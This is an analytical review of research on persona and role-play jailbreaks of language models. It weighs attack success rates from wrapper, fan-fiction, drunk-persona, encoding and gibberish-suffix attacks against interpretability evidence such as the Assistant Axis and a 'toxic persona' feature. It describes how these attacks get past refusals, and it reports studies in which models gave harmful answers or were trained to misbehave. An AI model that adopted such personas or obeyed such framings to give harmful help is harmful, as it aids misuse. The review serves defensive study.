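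A smaller test of Llama suggests the same thing. Chowdhury and colleagues took 32 requests and varied whether the scenario asked the model to help carry out an activity or to analyse it. The model refused every request to help carry it out, but gave harmful answers to between 53% and 81% of the requests for analysis, depending on the wording. The harmful answers came when the scenario called for text an analyst would write, rather than the help a criminal would want. The 32 requests were not a random sample, so the percentages mean little, but the difference is large.

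The pattern was weaker in a bigger model. The security-exercise wrapper raised harmful answers from 2.5% to 34.2% on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. That model still refused nearly two thirds of the wrapped requests, while the 8-billion-parameter version refused 8.5% of them. Letting a model reason before answering helped less than using a bigger one. Qwen3 still gave harmful answers to about nine in ten wrapped requests with its reasoning mode on.

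### The request still registers as harmful

A wrapper could succeed by disguising the request so that the model no longer treats it as harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues examined the models' internals to see whether this happens.

A language model represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, its internal state, which it updates layer by layer. For each harmful request, the researchers wrote a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They then subtracted the average state for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones, leaving a difference that should mostly reflect harmfulness. They measured this difference across the words of the request and at the markers just before the model starts its answer. A score of 1 means the difference was as strong as it had been without a wrapper, and 0 means it had disappeared.

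These are the ranges for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 on AdvBench:

| Outcome with the wrapper | At the request | Just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model stopped refusing | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| The model still refused | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |

Even when the jailbreak worked, the model distinguished harmful from harmless requests nearly as well as before while reading them. That difference had mostly disappeared by the time the model began to answer, and less of it remained when the model complied than when it refused. Chowdhury and colleagues call this weakening of the harm signal between request and response "safety-relay attenuation". The HarmBench requests gave a similar result. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) had already distinguished the signal for harmfulness from the signal for refusal.

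The missing system message affects these measurements too, except in Gemma, whose scores showed the same pattern. These models also process text from left to right, so instructions that come after a request cannot change how the model represented the request's own words. The models' design therefore guarantees some of the high scores in the middle column. The persona and scenario come before the request and could have changed those scores, so the result is still informative about their effect.

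The difference just before the answer might also shrink because the wrapper makes the model treat harmless requests more like harmful ones. When Llama received harmless requests wrapped in the security-exercise scenario and instructions, graders marked 31% of its answers as harmful and 14% as useful. Chowdhury and colleagues can't tell whether the answers had become more harmful or the graders mistook defensive advice for harmful advice.

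To test whether the weakened signal matters, the researchers restored the missing difference just before the answer. With the best settings, this brought back refusals in up to 100% of the cases where the wrapper had removed them. Removing the difference from plain requests stopped up to 96.8% of refusals. These results are exploratory because the researchers chose the settings on the same requests they used for the reported results.

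They then fixed their settings and tried to cancel the internal effect of one part of the wrapper at a time. Cancelling the scenario's effect, with the instructions present and no persona, reduced the rate of harmful answers by 13 to 72 points across the four models. Cancelling the instructions' effect, with the scenario present, reduced it by 11 to 35 points. Cancelling the persona's effect in the complete wrapper reduced it by 16 points in Gemma and 4 in Llama, and made almost no difference in the two Qwen models. The intervention was crude, since cancelling the scenario's effect also raised Gemma's refusal rate on harmless requests by 87 points.

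These measurements make it unlikely that the persona works by disguising the harmful request, but they don't show whether the model is writing as the persona. A model writing as a villain would presumably also recognise a harmful request and answer it anyway. More useful evidence is that little changed when the researchers cancelled the persona's effect.

### Writers who are numerous and mostly harmless

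In *Voices Across Registers*, Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether fan-fiction styles could get harmful requests past a model's safeguards. They used twelve styles from a large public archive, 290 harmful requests and eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The fan-fiction prompts had a mean success rate of 73.1%, compared with 27.8% for six earlier attacks.

One of those six attacks assigned the model a persona, and it was the weakest, succeeding 14.3% of the time. In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues combined each of the earlier attacks with the fan-fiction styles. This raised the persona attack's success rate about fivefold, to 75.2%, but the styles alone succeeded 76.9% of the time, so adding the persona did not help.

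Length explains part of the overall gap. When Luo and colleagues had a model rewrite the earlier attacks to the length of the fan-fiction prompts, the attacks' average success rate rose to about 35%. One of these attacks, which also imitates narrative writing, reached about 68%, so the advantage probably comes more from storytelling in general than from fan fiction in particular. The fan-fiction prompts had only a small advantage on DeepSeek V4 Pro, where they scored 56.7% and the earlier attacks 53.3%.

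The scores also depend on how the stories are graded. Luo and colleagues used four automatic graders and counted a success when at least two agreed. The overall rate ranged from about 53% to 69% depending on the grader, and one grader was the model that had written the prompts. A grader could easily mark a threatening scene as harmful even if it contained nothing a criminal could use.

These results fit poorly with the amplification argument because fan-fiction writers are neither rare nor harmful. Luo and colleagues describe their communities as large and "mostly-benign". A prompt in their style is strong evidence of a harmless hobbyist, so in the mixture model it should reduce the weight of harmful authors, but harmful answers became far more common. An ordinary author who may depict harm explains this much better than a rare author who intends it.

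Writers of romance and adventure seldom include working procedures in their stories. To the extent that the answers contain accurate instructions, the model must have combined a storyteller's register with knowledge from other kinds of writing, and nobody in the training text needs to have written anything like the result. This is a problem even for the amended argument suggested for the grandma prompt, that the user needs a writer who will share the information, whatever the motive.

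### Acting drunk

Drunkenness is closer to the kind of human failure the argument describes, though it is hardly rare. Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere (2026, *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities*) told five older models to answer as a drunk person and then gave them 100 harmful requests. The success rate ranged from 21% on GPT-4 to 90% on Mistral 7B. The grader counted any related help as a success, so these rates are probably too high.

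Shetty and colleagues also tried to separate drunkenness from its symptoms. They used one comparison prompt for a sober but uninhibited persona and another for a normal answer with many spelling and grammar mistakes.

| Model | Drunk | Sober but uninhibited | Mistakes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 45% | 35% | 26% |
| Llama 2 7B | 31% | 17% | 44% |

On GPT-3.5, the drunk persona worked best, which is what we would expect if the persona matters. On Llama 2, the mistakes worked better without the persona. Shetty and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from a combination of errors and loosened inhibitions, but the Llama 2 result doesn't fit that conclusion well.

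They found a similar split when they trained models on drunk writing instead of prompting them. They compared about 64,000 messages, mostly from a Reddit forum about being drunk, with ordinary conversations with added typing errors. The drunk messages made Llama 2 and Llama 3 more vulnerable than the misspelled conversations did, by 11 and 13 points. On Mistral 7B, the misspelled conversations increased vulnerability more, by 11 points. Removing abusive messages from the drunk collection generally did not make the trained models safer, so abuse is unlikely to be the main cause.

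Another test by Shetty and colleagues links the failures more clearly to the persona. The models read stories about people who knew a secret, then judged whether sharing it was acceptable. GPT-4 wrongly approved in 6% of the stories normally and in 54% when told to act drunk. For GPT-3.5, the figure rose from 0% to 73%. Drunk people are known for oversharing, so this failure fits the persona. But Shetty and colleagues report no comparison with typing errors alone on this test, and the errors could have made the models worse at following the stories.

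The harmful requests fit the drunk persona less well. The drunk models were especially likely to help with disinformation, fraud and malware. Drinking doesn't normally increase people's knowledge of malware, and drunk people's text messages are a poor source of information about it. The persona may have weakened the refusal, but the technical content must have come from somewhere else.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

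*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes an explanation of jailbreaks that doesn't refer to authors. It identifies two ways safety training can fail.

One explanation for why jailbreaks work is called competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but a prompt can make them conflict, for example by demanding an answer format that leaves no room for a refusal. The model then has to do badly at one of them.

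The second is mismatched generalization. Pre-training covers a much wider range of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form even though its safety training included few or no refusals of requests in that form.

To test the explanation, Wei and colleagues tried about thirty attacks on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Their main test used 32 harmful requests drawn from the two companies' own safety testing. The following are some of the success rates:

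| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% |
| Machiavellian persona | 75% | 0% |
| Made-up developer mode | 53% | 0% |
| Evil confidant persona | 0% | 0% |
| Encoded request | 34% | 38% |
| Several techniques combined, no persona | 94% | 81% |

The Machiavellian persona was among the best attacks on GPT-4, but it never worked on Claude. The evil confidant persona failed on every request with both models. A combination attack with no persona beat all of the role-play attacks. So a jailbreak did not require a persona, and using an evil one did not guarantee success.

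Later results for the same Machiavellian persona vary just as much. It scored 0% on Llama 2 and on later versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to benchmark results that Shetty and colleagues reproduce. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) reports a score above 90% on an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. All of these models were presumably trained on plenty of text about scheming and manipulative people, so differences in safety training explain the range from 0% to over 90% much better than differences in what the models learned about such people.

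The two failures of safety training that Wei and colleagues describe also account for much of the evidence above. The first is competing objectives. A persona prompt is an instruction to stay in character, and developers reward models for following instructions. That would explain why the closing instructions in Chowdhury and colleagues' wrappers had more effect than the persona. The second, mismatched generalization, fits the fan-fiction results. Luo and colleagues suggest that safety training includes too little writing in these registers, though they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of what the companies' training data contained.

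However, this explanation doesn't predict which of the competing objectives will win, so it would have fit a success for the evil confidant as well as a failure. A supporter of the persona view can also redescribe some of it as conditioning. A prompt that rules out refusals resembles the start of a conversation with an assistant who doesn't refuse, and the model continues accordingly. This redescription is reasonable, but it involves conditioning on a compliant assistant, which is not the kind of author the amplification argument is about.

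### Jailbreaks with no character

The two accounts differ most in their predictions for prompts that say nothing about a character. If jailbreaks depend on evidence about the author, such prompts should fail unless their form provides that evidence.

Large models, for example, learn to read Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, because the web contains a lot of it. Safety training contains much less of it, so a model may decode an encoded request and answer it without the usual refusal. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was less vulnerable to this than the more capable GPT-4 because it could not read the encoding well.

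Base64 is poor evidence that a writer is a criminal with something to hide, because people mostly use it for email attachments and software. Translation, which Wei and colleagues include among the ways of disguising a request, is even weaker evidence. People who speak a little-used language are no more likely to be criminals than people who speak English. A model can nevertheless understand their language from pre-training while having seen few refusals in it.

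Meaningless strings, like the ones Halder and colleagues studied, are harder to explain on either account. A computer finds them by trying many small changes and keeping those that make a compliant answer more likely. They are unlike anything in safety training, which partly fits mismatched generalization, but they are also unlike anything in pre-training.

Marks and colleagues accept that these strings appear to conflict with their persona selection model. They doubt that a language model treats such a string as a sign that the Assistant is willing to comply. They reply that the string exploits a fault in the language model, which makes it portray an unchanged Assistant badly, much as getting a novelist drunk would spoil the behaviour of the characters.

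In jailbreaks that use strings found by search, conditioning matters in a second step, after the string has produced the first few words of the answer. The search often aims only to make those words express agreement. Once they do, the most plausible Assistant is one that has agreed, so the model continues in the same way through ordinary prediction.

The reply has some independent support. Chowdhury and colleagues report that Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, identified an internal signal that controls refusal and found that gibberish strings suppress it. A fault in the model would be expected to interfere with refusal directly in this way. But the reply also makes the theory harder to test, because supporters could call any awkward result a fault. Marks and colleagues would count an odd output against the theory if it served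 some purpose other than portraying the character, but it is difficult to see how anyone could check this for a string of gibberish.

The reply defends the persona selection model by allowing that a jailbreak can succeed without changing the character. Even if this is right, it doesn't help the amplification argument, because a DAN prompt might also succeed by interfering with the refusal while leaving the Assistant persona in place. The success of other jailbreaks doesn't prove this, since role-play jailbreaks could work through a different mechanism.

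### Whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism

Kirch and colleagues tested whether different jailbreaks have the same cause. They combined 35 attacks with 300 harmful requests and gave the prompts to five open models. They then trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal state, to predict from the state at the end of the prompt whether the jailbreak would work. When trained on examples of every kind of attack, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on all five models, and more than 80% on three.

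The researchers next trained the probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks at a time and tested them on the one left out. The probes' average accuracy on the left-out attack was usually below 70%, and many did worse than guessing. Only the Mistral model, which had not had safety training, was a consistent exception. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

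That conclusion may be too strong. A probe learns whatever separates successes from failures in its examples, including quirks of the nine attacks in them, and it could miss a shared cause that was harder to detect. However, using the probes to change the models' internal states did alter how often the models complied, so the probes had detected something that affects compliance.

The most effective attack also differed between models. It was the Machiavellian persona on Mistral, a made-up developer mode on Llama 3.1 8B, a request for an encyclopedia article on Gemma, and, on the other two models, a prompt that dictated how the answer should begin. This variety would be surprising if every jailbreak worked by conditioning the model on the same harmful authors.

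These findings are compatible with the weakened refusal signal that Chowdhury and colleagues found. Kirch and colleagues looked for features that predict jailbreak success, while Chowdhury and colleagues studied what happens to refusal once a role-play prompt has worked. Gibberish, a developer mode and an intelligence briefing could each affect a model differently and still all weaken its refusal.

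Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, compared 33 attacks across 20 open models and found that persona attacks transferred from one model to another far more often than encoded ones. An attack was more likely to transfer if it was strong on the first model and if the two models represented harmless text in similar ways. When the researchers trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts, more attacks transferred between them.

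The transfer of persona attacks between models is some of the better evidence here for the persona view. Models trained on similar text should learn similar characters, so a prompt that calls up a propagandist in one should call him up in another. This fits Shah and colleagues' finding that personas written for GPT-4 also worked on Claude 2 and Vicuna. But plain-English scenarios and instructions also rely on what models have in common, while encoded requests work only on models that can read the code. Persona attacks could therefore transfer well simply because they are in ordinary language. Comparing them with plain-English attacks that have no persona would help separate the two explanations.

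## What happens inside the model when it leaves its default persona

A persona prompt might make a chatbot write as a villain, or it might only stop the Assistant from refusing. Both can produce very similar text, so researchers have looked for the character in the model's internal state. Chowdhury and colleagues found that the signal for a harmful request persists during role-play while the signal for refusal weakens, but they did not look for characters.

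### Finding a direction for a trait

The internal state is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A trait such as cruelty may correspond to a direction in that space. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) developed a widely used way of finding such directions and studied evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right) and a tendency to make things up. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and applies it to a model at different stages of training.

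To find a direction for evil, researchers ask a model the same questions under two opposite instructions, one to be evil and one to be harmless. A grader model scores the answers, and the researchers discard any that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait. They average the internal state over the words of the remaining answers in each group and subtract:

v = average state when evil − average state when harmless

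Whatever the two groups share, such as the subject of the questions, mostly cancels out. The result, v, is called a persona vector.

The vector might accompany evil answers without helping to cause them. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding a multiple of v to the model's internal state while it answers an ordinary question. If the answers turn evil without any instruction to be evil, the direction can produce the trait. Researchers can also subtract v from the internal state of a model that is already behaving badly, to test whether the bad behaviour depends on that direction. If the behaviour continues, the model has some other way of producing it.

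Chen and colleagues' vectors could strengthen or weaken a trait. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the vectors also predicted how training on narrow material would change a model's personality. Marks and colleagues report that instructions, sample answers and training data all act on the same vectors. The evil vector breaks down into smaller parts, including ones for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which respond to examples of these in pre-training text.

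This supports the first two steps of the amplification argument, at least for attitudes. The model learned something about malice in pre-training, and a prompt can bring it out. But the parts of the vector that Marks and colleagues list are ways of treating people or seeing the world, not technical skills.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues' results suggest even more strongly that these vectors don't carry expertise. They extracted persona vectors from copies of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, saved at 17 points during pre-training. The vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. The evil vector reached full strength by about 12 billion tokens, which the researchers attribute to evil being shallow and common online. Vectors from these early copies still changed the behaviour of the finished chatbot.

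A model at that early stage of training can barely write coherent text, so its evil vector can hardly contain a criminal's knowledge. Steering the finished model with that vector might still lead it to use knowledge it acquired later. The model also learned this kind of evil early because it is very common on the web, whereas the amplification argument is about writers the model would seldom imitate unprompted.

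The same study supports step 3, that post-training lowers the weight of bad characters without removing them. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers weakened the evil vector's effect, though the vector could still steer the model afterwards, and training on sample conversations did not weaken it. But steering requires access to the model's internals, so this doesn't show that a chat user could get the same result with a prompt.

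### A map of 275 roles

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They used three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and 275 roles, including gamers, oracles and hives. They wrote five instructions for each role and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They also asked the questions with the model in its default persona.

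Lu and colleagues averaged the model's internal state over its answers in each role, which gave a point for that role. Some roles had two points because the researchers separated full performances from those in which the model still called itself an AI. They then used principal component analysis, a standard method, to find the direction along which the points differed most.

In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical or unconventional characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The roles' positions along it correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. The default Assistant was 3% of the way in from one end, but well inside the range on the other main directions.

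The researchers therefore defined an Assistant Axis by subtracting the model's average state across all fully played roles from its average state as the default Assistant. A high value on this axis means that the model's state resembles its usual one, while a low value means that it has moved towards the average of the other characters. Those characters include pilgrims and whales, so a low value does not by itself mean that the model has adopted a criminal persona.

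The axis seems to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues fed the role-play answers to Gemma's base model, the roles' vectors were nearly identical to those in the post-trained version. Part of this similarity is expected, because both models processed the same answers, which the post-trained model had generated.

A second test avoids this problem. The researchers steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along the axis and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the models described more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose. So the Assistant appears to draw on helpful professionals the model had already learned to imitate, as the persona selection model predicts.

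### Persona jailbreaks on the axis

Lu and colleagues then tested the three models on 1,100 combinations of persona and question from Shah and colleagues' persona modulation prompts, covering 44 categories of harm by their count. The models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when given the question alone, and 65.3% to 88.5% of the time when also given the persona. The grader model agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200 answers.

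The personas were in the system message, so a user who can only type into the chat window might have less success.

Steering the models towards the Assistant substantially reduced harmful answers. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. Usually the model still answered but gave harmless advice. In one example, Llama played an eco-extremist and was asked how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment. Without steering, it suggested vandalism and cyber attacks, but when steered it suggested boycotts and reporting the businesses to regulators.

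This is some of the best evidence that a persona can do more than prevent refusals. Undoing the persona's effect brought back the Assistant's choice of advice, whereas it should mostly have brought back refusals if preventing them were all the persona did. Many of Shah and colleagues' questions were innocently worded, though, which probably made harmless advice easier to give. A request for bomb-making instructions leaves much less room for such advice, so steering might produce a refusal or have less effect.

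Steering away from the Assistant made the jailbreaks only slightly more successful, and too much steering degraded the answers. Lu and colleagues also steered models that had been given one of 50 ordinary professional roles and asked about their identity. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often made the models' writing mystical and theatrical. Losing the Assistant persona therefore tends to change a model's stated identity or its style, and it takes something more to make the model harmful.

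### Keeping the model near the Assistant

Constant steering could make a model worse at ordinary tasks, so Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the model moves too far from the Assistant. At each chosen layer, it changes the internal state h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the state h lies towards the Assistant, and τ is the minimum that the cap sets for this value. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 7, the smaller of 7 − 5 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 3, the smaller of 3 − 5 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2v to h, which raises ⟨h, v⟩ to 5.

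Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the values in their role-play and default answers, which was close to the Assistant's own average. They applied the cap to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later half of each model. They report no capping results for Gemma.

With the best settings, the cap reduced harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60%, with no measured loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. (Anthropic puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its plain-language summary.) Lu and colleagues chose the settings using these same prompts and tests, so the cap might do somewhat worse on new ones.

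If a persona gets harmful answers 65% to 88% of the time, a 60% reduction still leaves a rate of about 26% to 35%, far above the 0.5% to 4.5% without a persona. In those remaining cases, the model gave a harmful answer even though the cap kept it within the Assistant's usual range at the chosen layers. The axis may miss part of what changes when a model takes on a character. Or the Assistant may be giving some of the harmful answers itself while playing a part, as Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments with wrappers would suggest.

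Lu and colleagues also followed one persona jailbreak through a conversation. They told Qwen to be an information broker involved in insider trading, and its state started far from the Assistant. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, while practical ones, such as how a hobby investor should do research, moved it back. When later asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused half the time, though it had consistently answered earlier unethical requests. With the cap on, it still played the broker but refused such requests or suggested legal alternatives.

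This is the opposite of the gradual slide into a role that Shanahan and colleagues describe. The Assistant normally gives practical explanations, and giving them here seems to have drawn the model back to its default persona. That could limit how long a persona jailbreak lasts if the user mainly wants instructions, though the evidence is only one conversation.

In a larger experiment with simulated conversations, the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis, which suggests that this position depends heavily on what the user has just written. In the simple mixture model, evidence about the author accumulates over the whole conversation, so an old message should count as much as a new one. The result fits the mixture model poorly, but it is not a clean test because each message also reflects the conversation before it.

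### The angel and the demon

Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the Assistant leads to harm by running two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model took one of the 275 roles and answered a harmless question. In the second, it received a harmful question. They used 2,750 openings and paired each with 440 harmful questions.

The second answer was harmful more often when the first was further from the Assistant. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounted for only about 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the rate depended on the role. For example, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

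Leaving the default persona and adopting a harmful one are therefore separate effects. In the mixture model, the angel prompt shifts weight from the Assistant to harmless personas, while the demon prompt shifts it to harmful ones. The amplification argument depends on weight moving to harmful personas. If persona jailbreaks work mainly by weakening refusals, moving weight away from the Assistant could be enough.

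This distinction helps explain some earlier results. The neutral name "James Smith", which weakened Gemini's refusals in Collu and colleagues' tests, may only have moved the model away from its default. Deshpande and colleagues' "good person" and "bad person" prompts both assigned a persona, so the difference in toxicity between their outputs is better evidence of the second effect.

The demon's higher rate doesn't show that the model had acquired a demon's knowledge, since it may only have become more willing to share what the Assistant already knew. Lu and colleagues' experiment could help to settle this, because every role, including the hacker and the smuggler, received every harmful question. But they averaged the results for each opening over all 440 questions, which hides whether a role had a higher rate on questions about its own kind of harm.

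### The "toxic persona" feature

The Assistant Axis shows that a model has left its default persona, but gives little information about which character has replaced it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that seems to represent a particular kind of bad character. They were studying why training a model to give bad advice on one subject makes it malicious on others. For example, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

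Their main tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They looked for features that had become more active after the bad training, tested 1,000 of them by steering, and kept the ten that most strongly affected malicious behaviour.

The strongest feature was the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down suppressed malicious answers from the retrained models. In pre-training text, it activated most strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters.

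Wang and colleagues also tested how the toxic persona feature responds to jailbreaks. They took 15,000 prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection and used another model to pick out those that describe a transgressive persona in detail. The feature responded most strongly to these persona jailbreaks. It responded more strongly to a randomly chosen persona jailbreak than to a prompt from the rest of the collection 93% of the time. Against ordinary instructions from another dataset, the figure was 96%.

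The 93% is probably less impressive than it sounds. Wang and colleagues describe all 15,000 prompts as jailbreaks, but Shen and colleagues counted only 1,405 jailbreaks among their 15,140 prompts. If Wang and colleagues used nearly the whole collection, most of the "other jailbreaks" were ordinary prompts, and the comparison shows little about how persona jailbreaks differ from other kinds.

Even so, this is the most direct evidence that public persona jailbreaks activate something the model learned from text about bad people. It supports step 2 of the amplification argument better than any attack success rate can. But Wang and colleagues only measured how the feature responded to the prompts, and did not turn it down during a jailbreak to see whether the model would then refuse. A model has to represent a wicked character to understand a description of one, so the feature could be active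 even while the Assistant was writing the answer.

The pre-training examples also may not come from harmful authors, since a novelist or a reporter can quote a morally questionable character. Such a quotation is evidence of an author who writes about bad people. The comical tone of the steered answers also suggests this kind of author, because real criminals seldom talk like cartoon villains. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm or fiction.

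Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to trace such features to their sources. They studied four open models and found a similar feature in Gemma 3 27B, which responds to attempts to put the assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. When they turned this feature up, 62% of the model's answers to a set of open-ended questions were malicious, compared with at most 35% when they trained the same model on bad advice.

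They then searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated this feature and similar ones. Many were blogs and opinion posts about politics or morality, or fan pages describing fictional characters. Villains and domination were recurring themes. If this is where models learn about bad characters, they learn mostly from fans and bloggers, who are numerous and usually harmless. Luo and colleagues' fan-fiction results raised a similar problem for the amplification argument.

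Vetter and colleagues' evidence is indirect, however. The companies have not published their training text, so the web pages only stand in for it, and a page that activates a feature may not have helped create it. Training the models on the pages did not reliably make them malicious. Training them on questions and answers that another model wrote from the pages worked better, but at most 11% of their answers were malicious.

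Wang and colleagues rewarded versions of OpenAI's o3-mini for giving incorrect answers and read the reasoning the models wrote before answering. Some of it mentioned taking on another persona, such as "AntiGPT" or DAN, so models had evidently learned DAN as a character by 2025.

### Whether the Assistant is still there

This leaves open whether a role replaces the Assistant or the Assistant performs it. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) addressed this question with a sparse autoencoder and Gemma 3 4B, a small model. They sent the model emotional messages under its default persona and under four others: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. They also had it write stories that had their own characters.

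Features linked to the Assistant stayed active in role-play. One that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of answers for every persona, including the dog. Another, which represents Gemma as Google's language model, was active in 11% to 68% of answers, depending on the persona. In the stories, nearly all of the features linked to the Assistant were active in about 2% of cases or fewer.

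Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role-play persona keeps a core of the Assistant and adds its own style and subject matter. This supports the view that a persona prompt asks the Assistant to do an impression. It also suggests that fictional framing may work differently from assigning a persona, because story characters seem to lack this core. Part of that difference arises because a story doesn't reply to the user, so the model has no occasion to validate the user's feelings.

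Danilov and colleagues found features that mark an immersed performance, in which the model speaks as the character instead of describing how it would play the part. One of these features was active in at least 90% of the answers for each persona and in 8% of the default Assistant's answers. The default Assistant was more likely to enter this mode when users expressed strong emotions, such as anger or stress.

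The four personas were harmless, and the model received only a short label for each. A page-long description of a ruthless criminal might displace many more of the Assistant's features. Repeating the measurements with Shah and colleagues' prompts would show whether those features are still active when the model gives a harmful answer.

### What the methods can miss

Most of these results come from small and mid-sized open models, because researchers outside AI companies need models whose internals they can access. The three models Lu and colleagues studied either weren't trained for extended reasoning or had it switched off. GPT-4o was a leading commercial model, but far more capable models have since replaced it.

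Behavioural tests suggest that larger models can also leave their default persona. *ContextEcho* (2026) compared 23 leading models from ten organisations and found that many, though not all, noticeably changed how they spoke and described themselves during long coding sessions. Lu and colleagues had found that coding kept models close to the Assistant, but their conversations lasted 15 turns at most. *ContextEcho* measured manner and identity, so it doesn't show that the models became more harmful.

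The Assistant Axis also depends on the choice of roles. Its far end is the average of the roles on a list that Lu and colleagues drew up with a chatbot's help. A list with more swindlers and fewer ghosts would have given a somewhat different axis. A single line is also a crude description of a character, as the angel and the demon show. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the usual method fails to find a direction for some traits, even though researchers can recover one from a retrained version of the same model. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the trait.

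Marks and colleagues raise a more general concern about this kind of evidence. Features that a model keeps from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those it develops in post-training. If so, researchers will mostly find features from pre-training and overestimate how much of the model's behaviour comes from characters it learned then. Marks and colleagues compare this to the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where it is easiest to look.

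Wang and colleagues' study is a clear example of the risk that researchers will find the features they expect and miss others. They trained their sparse autoencoder on pre-training text because they expected the important features to form there, so it was well suited to finding characters from that text. If post-training also taught GPT-4o to obey elaborate instructions, regardless of the persona they assigned, that habit could help a DAN prompt succeed without appearing among the features the researchers examined.

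## How harmful the elicited answers are

According to the amplification argument, persona prompts can make dangerous output common. This is true only if the answers help the person who asked for them. Many published success rates come from graders that check mainly for refusals or harmful-sounding content, so they can count useless answers as successes.

### Answers that only sound harmful

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which someone asked a jailbroken chatbot for help with a phone scam. The chatbot replied with a gleeful, villainous opening line, some encoded text and an invitation to state the request. Human raters gave this reply the lowest possible score because it contained nothing useful, while a GPT-4 grader gave it the highest, citing its enthusiasm.

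StrongREJECT, the test they built to avoid such mistakes, consists of 313 forbidden questions and its own grader. The grader is a language model that decides whether an answer is a refusal and then rates how specific and how convincing it is. The score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Souly and colleagues convert the two ratings from a scale of 1 to 5 to a scale of 0 to 1. An answer with 3 for specificity and 5 for convincingness therefore scores (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, while a refusal always scores 0. An answer to some other, harmless question counts as a refusal. The grader mostly ignores disclaimers, since a criminal would ignore them too.

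To check the grader, human raters scored the same answers as someone who wanted to carry out the request would. On average, the grader's scores were almost the same as theirs. Most earlier graders scored answers too high, especially programs that only search for common refusal phrases. The grader that Shah and colleagues used for persona modulation scored answers about 0.23 too high on average, although their own check had suggested that it missed harmful answers. The two results probably differ because Shah and colleagues looked for any harmful content, while Souly and colleagues looked for useful help.

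Souly and colleagues then tried 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. On GPT-4o, only two averaged above 0.5, and about two thirds averaged below 0.2. The 37 included the Machiavellian persona, the evil confidant and two versions of the made-up developer mode, but Souly and colleagues don't single out any of these as effective. The best attacks had another model rewrite each request. Some of these used Zeng and colleagues' persuasion techniques, and one was PAIR, a program that keeps revising a prompt until it works and can use role-play. So famous characters did poorly as fixed templates, but role-play might still help when a program fits it to the request.

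If an attacker could choose the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each question, the average score would rise to between 0.95 and 0.99, depending on the model. This supports the fourth step of the amplification argument, in which users search for a prompt that works.

An answer can get a perfect score without being very dangerous, because Souly and colleagues chose questions that an ordinary person with internet access could answer well in under an hour. The test therefore shows whether a jailbreak gets good answers to easy questions, but it provides little evidence about expert knowledge.

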